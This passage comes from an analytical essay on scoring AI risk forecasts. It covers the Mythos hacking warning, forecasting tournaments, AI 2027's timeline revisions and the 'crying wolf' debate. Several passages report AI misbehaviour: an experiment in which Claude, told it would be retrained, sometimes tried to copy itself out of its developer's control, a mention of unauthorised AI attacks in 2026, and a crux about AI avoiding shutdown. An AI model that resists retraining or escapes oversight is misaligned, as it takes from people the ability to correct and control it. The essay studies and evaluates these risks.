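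Criminal harm is much harder to measure than capability. The Google case in May and the intrusion an AI company reported in November 2025 show that attackers use AI for serious work, but not how many attacks would not have happened without it. The figures that Bengio and colleagues collected compare 2024 with 2025, before Mythos existed. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, which it admits is difficult to estimate. If AI had added 5%, the extra damage would be $25 billion, a very large harm that could easily go undetected because the total is so uncertain.

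Better data would cover the same kinds of attack over time and show whether the attackers used AI. Insurers and the companies that investigate break-ins could collect some of it. They could also measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, since the warnings most directly imply faster attacks. A security worker who commented on Wiblin's article thought the shrinking delay was already the biggest problem, because it gives defenders less time to respond.

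The warnings may soon face a better test if open-weight models reach the level of Mythos Preview. Companies can monitor how people use the models they host, but they can't monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. In 2025 the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on AISI's hacking tests, and AISI later found a smaller gap. A 6-to-10-month gap would put open-weight models at Mythos Preview's level between October 2026 and February 2027, though AISI cautions that the earlier gap may not predict how soon they match such a large jump. If they do match it, and a year then passes without a clear rise in damaging attacks, the practitioners who doubted the warnings will have a much stronger case than they had in May.

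### What GPT-2 should have taught people about Mythos

In 2019 OpenAI supported its warning about GPT-2 with samples of text and a list of possible misuses. Outsiders could see that the writing was often poor, but they could not test whether it would deceive anyone. In 2026 Anthropic named particular flaws in particular programs, and the developers of those programs could confirm them. For the flaws it did not name, it published hashes so that its claims could be checked later. A government institute published its own tests within days. Anthropic's warning was much easier to prove wrong, so the fact that it survived these checks deserves more weight.

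The likely misusers were also different. OpenAI monitored forums and found amateurs who talked about GPT-2 but could do little with it. Professional criminals and state agencies were already hacking for money or secrets, and by early 2026 many of them were using AI. Unlike generated propaganda, a working exploit also doesn't need anyone to believe it. The reasons GPT-2 did so little harm therefore mostly didn't apply to Mythos.

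Withholding GPT-2 and Mythos Preview could gain only a little time. Two students published a copy of GPT-2 after six months, and OpenAI had a rival to Mythos Preview within weeks. The delay in 2019 mainly let people study and discuss the model, but in 2026 defenders could use each week to fix flaws, so even a short delay had a measurable practical benefit.

Someone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to be sceptical in April 2026. Amodei and Clark had both helped to announce GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, so the earlier warning was part of their record. A simple way to use a short record is Laplace's rule of succession. If k of a source's n previous warnings were correct, the chance that the next one is correct is

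(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no record, this gives 50%. Counting GPT-2 as a false alarm, which is harsh, would lower the figure to 1/3, or 33%. Suppose AISI's results were then four times as likely if Anthropic had described its model fairly as if it had exaggerated. The odds in Anthropic's favour would rise from 1:2 to 2:1, or 67%, so this one independent test should have counted for more than GPT-2.

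The memory of GPT-2 was more useful for judging what would happen next. The misuse that OpenAI feared took between one and five years to appear, and much of it was ordinary spam. In April, after AISI's tests and the confirmed flaws, a calibrated observer could have put the probability that Anthropic's account of its model was right at perhaps 80%, and the probability that a rival would catch up within the year at about the same. The observer could have put the probability of a public disaster by the end of May at no more than a few per cent. They would not have had to retract any of these estimates after the quiet weeks that followed or the later tests of GPT-6 Astra.

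## Forecasts that were scored: tournaments, expert panels and published scenarios

The Five Eyes agencies left both the deadline and the amount of damage open in their warning about AI hacking. The organisers of a forecasting tournament have to settle such details before anyone answers, by fixing the wording of each question and the date on which they will judge it. Participants give probabilities, which the organisers score with a formula such as the Brier score. A forecaster who gave 5% to something that then happened gets a bad score, regardless of any explanation they offer.

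Forecasts can be scored only on questions whose answers eventually become known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks (threats of human extinction or permanent collapse), because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good near-term stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock then helped run a large tournament on those risks.

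### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and asked them 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate technology. Some questions could be answered within two or three years, and others not until 2100. Participants read each other's reasoning and could earn money by persuading others.

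The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a global catastrophe, including extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI, and months of discussion changed few minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. They thought it made more sense if people look for support for what they already believe when they don't expect a score that could embarrass them. As evidence, they pointed out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

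The first of those facts also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger comes from AI systems nobody has built yet should agree with the sceptics about next year but disagree with them about 2080. Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, by which time they had forgotten the original reasoning.

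A commenter who had read the full report noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median partly reflects one community's views. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

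The numbers may also depend on how the question was asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, a gap as large as that between 5% and 1 in 20 million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the format, which is plausible but was a guess.

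### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions. For the four about how well AI would do on particular tests, its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
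| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by more on every question. The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and those ratios multiply to about 65. As a rough guide, Bayes' rule implies that someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts' views by about 65 to 1, if the outcomes were independent.

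The four results are not independent, since all of them depended on language models improving quickly and two were tests of mathematics. If they are counted as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. The right figure lies between that and the one that assumes independence, and is probably closer to 3 to 1.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 600,000.

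Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither beat either of two simple methods, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. This is only limited evidence that they forecast badly, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and predicting no change does very well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the current trend.

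An earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result for AI. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and scores on MATH fell in the far tail of their forecasts. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

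The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. This is weak evidence either way on whether people who were wrong about AI's progress are also wrong to be calm about extinction, because accuracy on questions such as hydrogen prices has little to do with judging AI. A separate ranking based on four closely related AI outcomes would mostly reflect luck.

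The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made a much bigger error than misjudging a test score.

### Eight weeks of argument between worried and unworried people

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller and more intense project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed strongly worked together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls with eleven people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants, who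 were all experts in relevant fields. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

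The institute considered several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was a poor one, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. Both groups thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see a demonstration.

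The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, of a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a collapse in population and widespread misery. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", though in public debate people would probably describe such a person as dismissing the danger.

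The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that answering this question would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

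It is hard to do much better, because a person's present estimate must equal the average of what they would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic at 1% thinks that a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if it did and fall to 0.41% if it did not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41, or about 1%. The answer is very informative to the sceptic, who might more than triple the estimate, but even the higher estimate would be far below 25%.

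Neither the worried group's forecast of 25% nor the sceptics' 0.12% can be scored in 2030, but we can check whether the participants change their minds as they said they would. The worried participants said they would be less concerned if years of progress passed without the dangerous capabilities appearing, and the sceptics said real demonstrations would move them. It would be worth asking the sceptics now how much the unauthorised attacks by AI models in the summer of 2026 changed their views.

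Academics who try this kind of collaboration in other fields report being somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers could usually run an experiment together, which is impossible for forecasts about the year 2100.

### Too little alarm about a capability, too much about its use

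The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2025 survey on epidemics to avoid this problem by tying a harm to milestones that could be observed soon. OpenAI's o3 reached one of them, matching top virologists, years before most participants expected. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

This was a large error toward too little alarm. People who plan safeguards for a capability they expect in five years will not have them ready if it arrives in the same year. The participants did think safeguards would work. The median specialist put the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against tricking the models, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the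 estimate dropped to 0.4%.

By the specialists' own figures, o3's result should have raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters some months later, before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were known, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the estimate higher.

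The comparison is imperfect because most of the people were probably different, superforecasters made up a larger share, and a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less while another quarter gave 1% or more. But it suggests that what experts say about how they would react to a future test is a poor guide to how they do react. Perhaps they saw an AI pass the test and decided that the test measured less than they had supposed.

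Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about the trial's result. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, but only 5.2% did. Of the 65 people who answered again after hearing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest revision in the right direction seems reasonable, given how little statistical power the trial had.

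The two surveys suggest a pattern, though two cases are not many. Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written test, and they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory more than it did. Correcting the first error by assuming that everything about AI comes sooner than expected would have made the second error worse.

Respondents also forecast the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are useful to have on record because respondents made them just after seeing how wrong they had been.

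### AI 2027 and its dates

Most tournament questions stand alone, but a scenario joins many predictions into a single story, which makes it more vivid and much less likely to come true in every detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes vastly more capable than any human by the end of that year.

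In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his coauthors had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its overall timing matched Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when they began writing in January 2024. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

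So the year in the title was no later than either author's median. It was close to the year they thought most likely, which can come before the median. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, give no other year more than 15%, and spread the remaining probability over several decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive later.

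In late 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates, and newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that several articles exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, and that some mistook Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. Both objections are correct. The group also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and it should have expected readers to remember 2027 from the scenario's title, *AI 2027*.

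The post lists their past medians, most with links to where they had stated them at the time. It is an unusually complete record.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
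| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The 2070 figure is reconstructed from a forecast Kokotajlo made on Metaculus, and the last row subtracts the year and a half that both men took off their estimates that spring. Over eight years, they moved their predicted dates decades earlier, then pushed them back by two to four years, which was the only change the press covered, and then reversed part of that delay.

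One way to check a forecaster who keeps changing a predicted date is to track how many years away the event is in each forecast. That interval should shrink as time passes, but it never does if the forecaster always says "in three years". Kokotajlo held to 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so the interval fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. It then grew to nearly five years by January 2026. By April it was about three and a quarter years, almost exactly what it had been when the scenario came out a year earlier. One year of these changes proves little, but if the interval is still three years in 2028, the critics will have a good case.

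### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress went at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

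Accuracy varied widely between individual predictions. The scenario predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025. They started at 72% and reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors reported that progress on the length of coding tasks models could complete was on schedule compared with their actual model, but a third too slow compared with a graph they had published that contained an error.

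Other forecasters made similar mistakes that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey meant to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*. Respondents had learned from 2022 that test scores rise faster than expected, but this time their forecast was slightly too high. They expected 88% on the same software test by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

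The authors graded their qualitative predictions more leniently. They judged most to be on pace but conceded that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. The scenario also said that by late 2025 a leading model could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The authors called this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safeguards. "Unresolved" would have been a fairer grade, since both companies had acted because they could not rule the danger out, and the laboratory trial found no detectable benefit to novices from that year's models.

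### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

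One reason they gave was that the length of coding task AI can complete, which METR measures by how long people need for the task, had been growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take people one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold reduction saves 1.6 doublings, which at a steady four months each brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his revision was based on an impression, as he acknowledged, and much of the rest on measurements that others could check.

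The next update, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the dates slightly and added a method that is simple enough to follow by hand. Let U be how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The authors assume that U − 1, the extra speed, doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(U at automated coder − 1) / (U today − 1)]

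Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the finish and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which points to the first half of 2028. The result depends heavily on today's speed-up. If it is 1.04, which he treated as something like a lower bound, the wait is 5 × log₂(19/0.04), or about 44 months.

Two other methods, based on METR's measurements and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. That seems a little generous, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They admitted in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland, in contrast, adjusted for unknown mistakes in the team's models. The 2025 model had given December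 2028 for a similar milestone, and Lifland had moved that estimate to 2030. Lifland now thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and again moved the model's estimate later, but by less.

The authors also regraded the scenario and now estimate that real progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The rise from 65% can't all be attributed to faster progress, because they removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the worst misses. They disclosed this openly, and there is a case for dropping a prediction about a test that no longer matters. But a forecaster's record should keep its failures, and they could have reported a separate score for recent months instead.

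### The five tests applied to AI 2027

These revisions do better on the five tests than most in the earlier cases. The authors named the assumptions that had changed, such as the doubling time, and moved their dates by amounts that anyone can look up. Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022 because, he said, he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", two of the benchmarks that had surprised the tournament's forecasters. Every update also contains new predictions. In the scenario, at the end of 2026 the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is valued at $2.5 trillion, and AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast.

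The forecasters' record of treating hits and misses alike is more mixed. They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise, but then wondered whether they should have picked a better measure because AI "does seem much more salient". They may be right, but people rarely look for a better measure after a prediction succeeds. They were blunter about their prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and called that section "more of a miss".

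The last test is whether an excuse was stated beforehand. The forecasters stressed in 2025 that they were very uncertain about the year, so they can fairly cite that now. The condition they have attached since the Q2.5 update deserves more scrutiny. Their forecasts now apply only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, but they had not made it clear. Stating the condition is an improvement, and they did so before the forecast dates arrived, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But companies and governments will always do something that slows AI a little. Unless the forecasters say how much slowing would void a forecast, they will be able to set aside almost any miss.

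The graded predictions concern test scores, computing power, revenue and the behaviour of companies, so they do not test the claim that made the scenario famous, that AI might destroy humanity. If all of them had come true on time, people who already believed in the danger would have considered it more urgent, but the sceptics from the adversarial collaboration could have accepted them all and still put the risk at 0.12%.

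Some people have begun to grade scenarios written by others. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, in which he expected AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-weight models would fade away. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which scenario writers could usefully do too.

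### Rewriting a warning so that someone can score it

The scores so far show fairly clearly that capability forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated the pace of progress, often badly, and that those made in 2025 erred in both directions. The scores provide almost no evidence about catastrophe, because a few years without one barely test a forecast of a small risk, and most of the people who answered questions about 2100 will die before those answers can be scored.

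More frequent questions would help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of who is accurate. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy about once a month. Asking the same people repeatedly should show who changes their mind after a surprise. Two surveys on epidemics had different respondents, so it was only possible to guess who had changed theirs.

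Many prominent warnings still don't include a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of Anthropic's statements, such as those that say "we expect", sound like a probability above 50%, while others do not. Redwood thinks events will clearly refute the prediction by the middle of 2027, but without a number, nobody will be able to say how wrong Anthropic was.

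Take a common warning of this kind: "AI could soon let amateurs make biological weapons." It has no date, no probability and no test, and "could" makes it nearly impossible to refute. A worried forecaster might replace it with this:

> If researchers repeat Active Site's laboratory trial with at least 150 novices and the best AI models of 2028, and publish the results by the end of 2029, there is a 30% chance that at least 25% of the novices with AI will complete the three core tasks and at most 10% of those with only the internet will. That result would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 0.7%.

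The first sentence can be scored within a few years. It commits the forecaster to something surprising, since the median respondent in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 11% of novices with AI to succeed even in 2030. If the result appears, the forecaster, who said 30%, gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, while someone who said 5% gets 0.90. If it does not appear, the scores are 0.09 and 0.0025. If nobody repeats the trial, the forecast cannot be scored.

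The second sentence connects the capability to the harm, using the risk that Parry's respondents gave for roughly that result. It also commits the forecaster to lowering the estimate to about 0.13% if the trial falls short, because a 30% chance of a 0.7% risk and a 70% chance of a 0.13% risk average to today's 0.3%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a bad result but not lower it after a good one does not really believe the 0.3%. An AI company could tie a policy to the same figures, for instance by promising to relax its filters on biology questions if two trials of this size find no benefit to novices.

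## The dispute over whether safety advocates cried wolf

Few public warnings about AI come with a probability and a date, so most people judge whoever gives them by a general impression of how earlier warnings turned out. That impression is often poor. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, an investor in the same discussion, thought new technology typically provoked such fears. She said people had once expected "everything from trains to electricity" to end the world.

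Roose described a loss of trust, while Guo dismissed the fear itself. In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared more bluntly that the "doomer" story had been wrong. Its believers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, he said, but the leading companies' models were performing about equally well.

Neither Roose nor Guo named a forecast whose date had passed, but the charge of crying wolf doesn't require one. Advocates have asked for pauses, audits and strict rules for one generation of models after another, and companies have released each generation without a catastrophe. If advocates never say which of their fears about the last generation were mistaken, the people whom the next rule would burden have good reason to discount the next warning.

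### Trains, electricity and nuclear war

An AI safety supporter checked Guo's examples for an online essay in early 2025 and found no sign that anyone credible had expected trains or electricity to end the world. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the motion of trains was driving passengers mad, and by-laws assigned "insane persons" to a separate carriage. New Yorkers demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after a series of fatal accidents, and Thomas Edison campaigned against alternating current while selling the rival system.

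Guo's remark is therefore wrong if taken literally. A weaker version is still true: expert alarm is not enough to establish a danger, since the doctors were experts and the epidemic of railway madness was imaginary. A fair comparison would also include technologies whose dangers the authorities played down, such as leaded petrol.

Two online commenters doubted that false alarms make people stop listening to a movement. One noted that campaigners have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and that people still take them seriously. The other cited the American campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, saying that its supporters made specific predictions about the effects of repeal that proved almost entirely false, and suffered no serious consequences. These examples may be unrepresentative, because movements that lost their audience are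 much harder to recall. The nuclear campaigners could also point to Hiroshima, while those who warn of human extinction from AI have no comparable event to cite.

### An open call for failed predictions

The same writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the replies met the writer's standard, which the writer admitted was high. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views.

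The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist. If there were 20 such predictions, and each had a 5% chance that somebody would remember it and reply to the writer, the chance of receiving none would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If there were only three, it would be 86%, a little over twice as likely. The writer's other observation is more persuasive. Critics who had published the accusation, including an opinion writer in Forbes, had reason to cite a failed prediction, but those the writer checked had not done so.

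The high standard also excluded forecasts of when AI would arrive, demands for regulation and warnings without a date. Some respondents brought up GPT-2, but the writer reasonably set it aside because OpenAI had worried about misinformation and similar misuse.

The writer also defended Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 expected AI to become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years. The writer argued that nobody could fairly accuse Hinton of crying wolf until 2043. That is too generous, because people can begin to lose confidence in the forecast in 2028, although they can't call it false until 2043. For example, if someone thinks there is an 80% chance that such AI will arrive between 2028 and 2043, with every year equally likely, and it has not arrived by the middle of that period, the chance that it will arrive by 2043 falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. Hinton's forecast was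 also about how intelligent AI would become, so AI that arrived on time would confirm it even if it did no harm.

Several people who commented on the essay thought that misleading summaries of research should count as crying wolf too. In December 2024, researchers reported an experiment in which they told the AI model Claude that they would retrain it to behave worse. When they gave it an opportunity, Claude sometimes tried to copy itself out of its developer's control. A popular Twitter account turned this into a warning that its readers might soon be dead. One of the researchers complained that the post implied they had caught the model trying to escape in the real world.

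Another commenter thought the post was a fair abridgement, because any short summary leaves out context. People may say that a man attacked someone, for example, without mentioning that he was drunk and angry. A third replied that a closer comparison would be a man whom experimenters had secretly drugged to see whether he would attack. The third commenter has the better argument, because the arranged circumstances affect how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Readers who take such a post at face value will expect an emergency, and when none follows they will trust the next report less, even though the post was not a prediction by the researchers.

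### What the 2023 appeals said

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, and said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the risks were manageable. It did not say that the next model would cause a catastrophe, or give a date for one, but critics often cite it and another public appeal from that year as if they had predicted disaster.

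The companies did not pause as the letter had asked, and the stronger models that followed caused no catastrophe. This counts only against a high estimate of the risk from those next few models. The letter was a precautionary warning and stated no such estimate, though its signatories may have held one. Many people still remember the outcome as a refutation. It is fair to ask the signatories why the pause should have begun at GPT-4, since a demand to stop immediately suggests that the next step was unusually risky.

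In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no date, probability or specific policy proposal. People who thought extinction almost certain could sign it, and so could people who put the risk at only 0.1%, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Leaving out a probability made broad agreement possible, but it also let readers assume that every signatory was close to despair.

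That spring, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, wrote in Time magazine that building superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like existing conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. His prediction was confident, but it was also conditional and undated, so the release of less capable models did not test it.

### Compute thresholds as implied predictions

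Proposed rules give critics better evidence than the two appeals because a rule has to specify which models it covers. One reply to the Twitter request concerned a 2023 report by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. The report classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations as able to threaten humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers did not intend. It proposed outside audits and strict security, and said developers should pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy".

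A common approximation shows which models fell into this class:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Both were above the lower limit. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and anyone could download Llama 2 from the summer of 2023.

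The essay calls the low limit a mistake but argues that a proposal for regulation is not a prediction. This is only partly right. Asking for an audit doesn't predict a disaster, but The Future Society also said what models in this class could do if something went wrong, which is a claim about dangerous capability. That claim was wrong for models like GPT-3, which could not have threatened humanity whatever goals they had. The upper end of the class was a thousand times larger, so the claim's failure at the lower end is little evidence about whether it holds there.

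A record of harmless models is also evidence about a stated probability. Suppose developers release 200 models above the lower limit, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 0.1% each, it would be about 82%. So 200 harmless models would be fairly good evidence against a risk of 1% per model, but very little evidence against 0.1%. The evidence is weaker still if the models resemble one another, because their risks are then not independent.

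Another respondent alleged that the protest group StopAI had once warned of sudden extinction from any model above 10^23 operations, demanded the deletion of such models, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this. If true, it is the clearest false alarm the search found, and deleting the claim without explaining what was wrong with it would fail the first test of a genuine revision. A commenter on the essay suspected that most of the low thresholds critics circulate came from proposals on matters such as legal liability, and that some were invented. Anyone compiling a list of false alarms should therefore check what each threshold was meant to do.

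Higher thresholds have had the opposite problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses how companies could agree to slow AI development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this total includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less". The former US executive order's threshold of 10^26 would have missed all the models below that figure.

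Better training methods explain much of this, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a model needs C₀ operations today and methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years an equally able model needs

C = C₀ / gᵗ

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and would soon afterwards fall below the European Union's threshold as well. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models over time.

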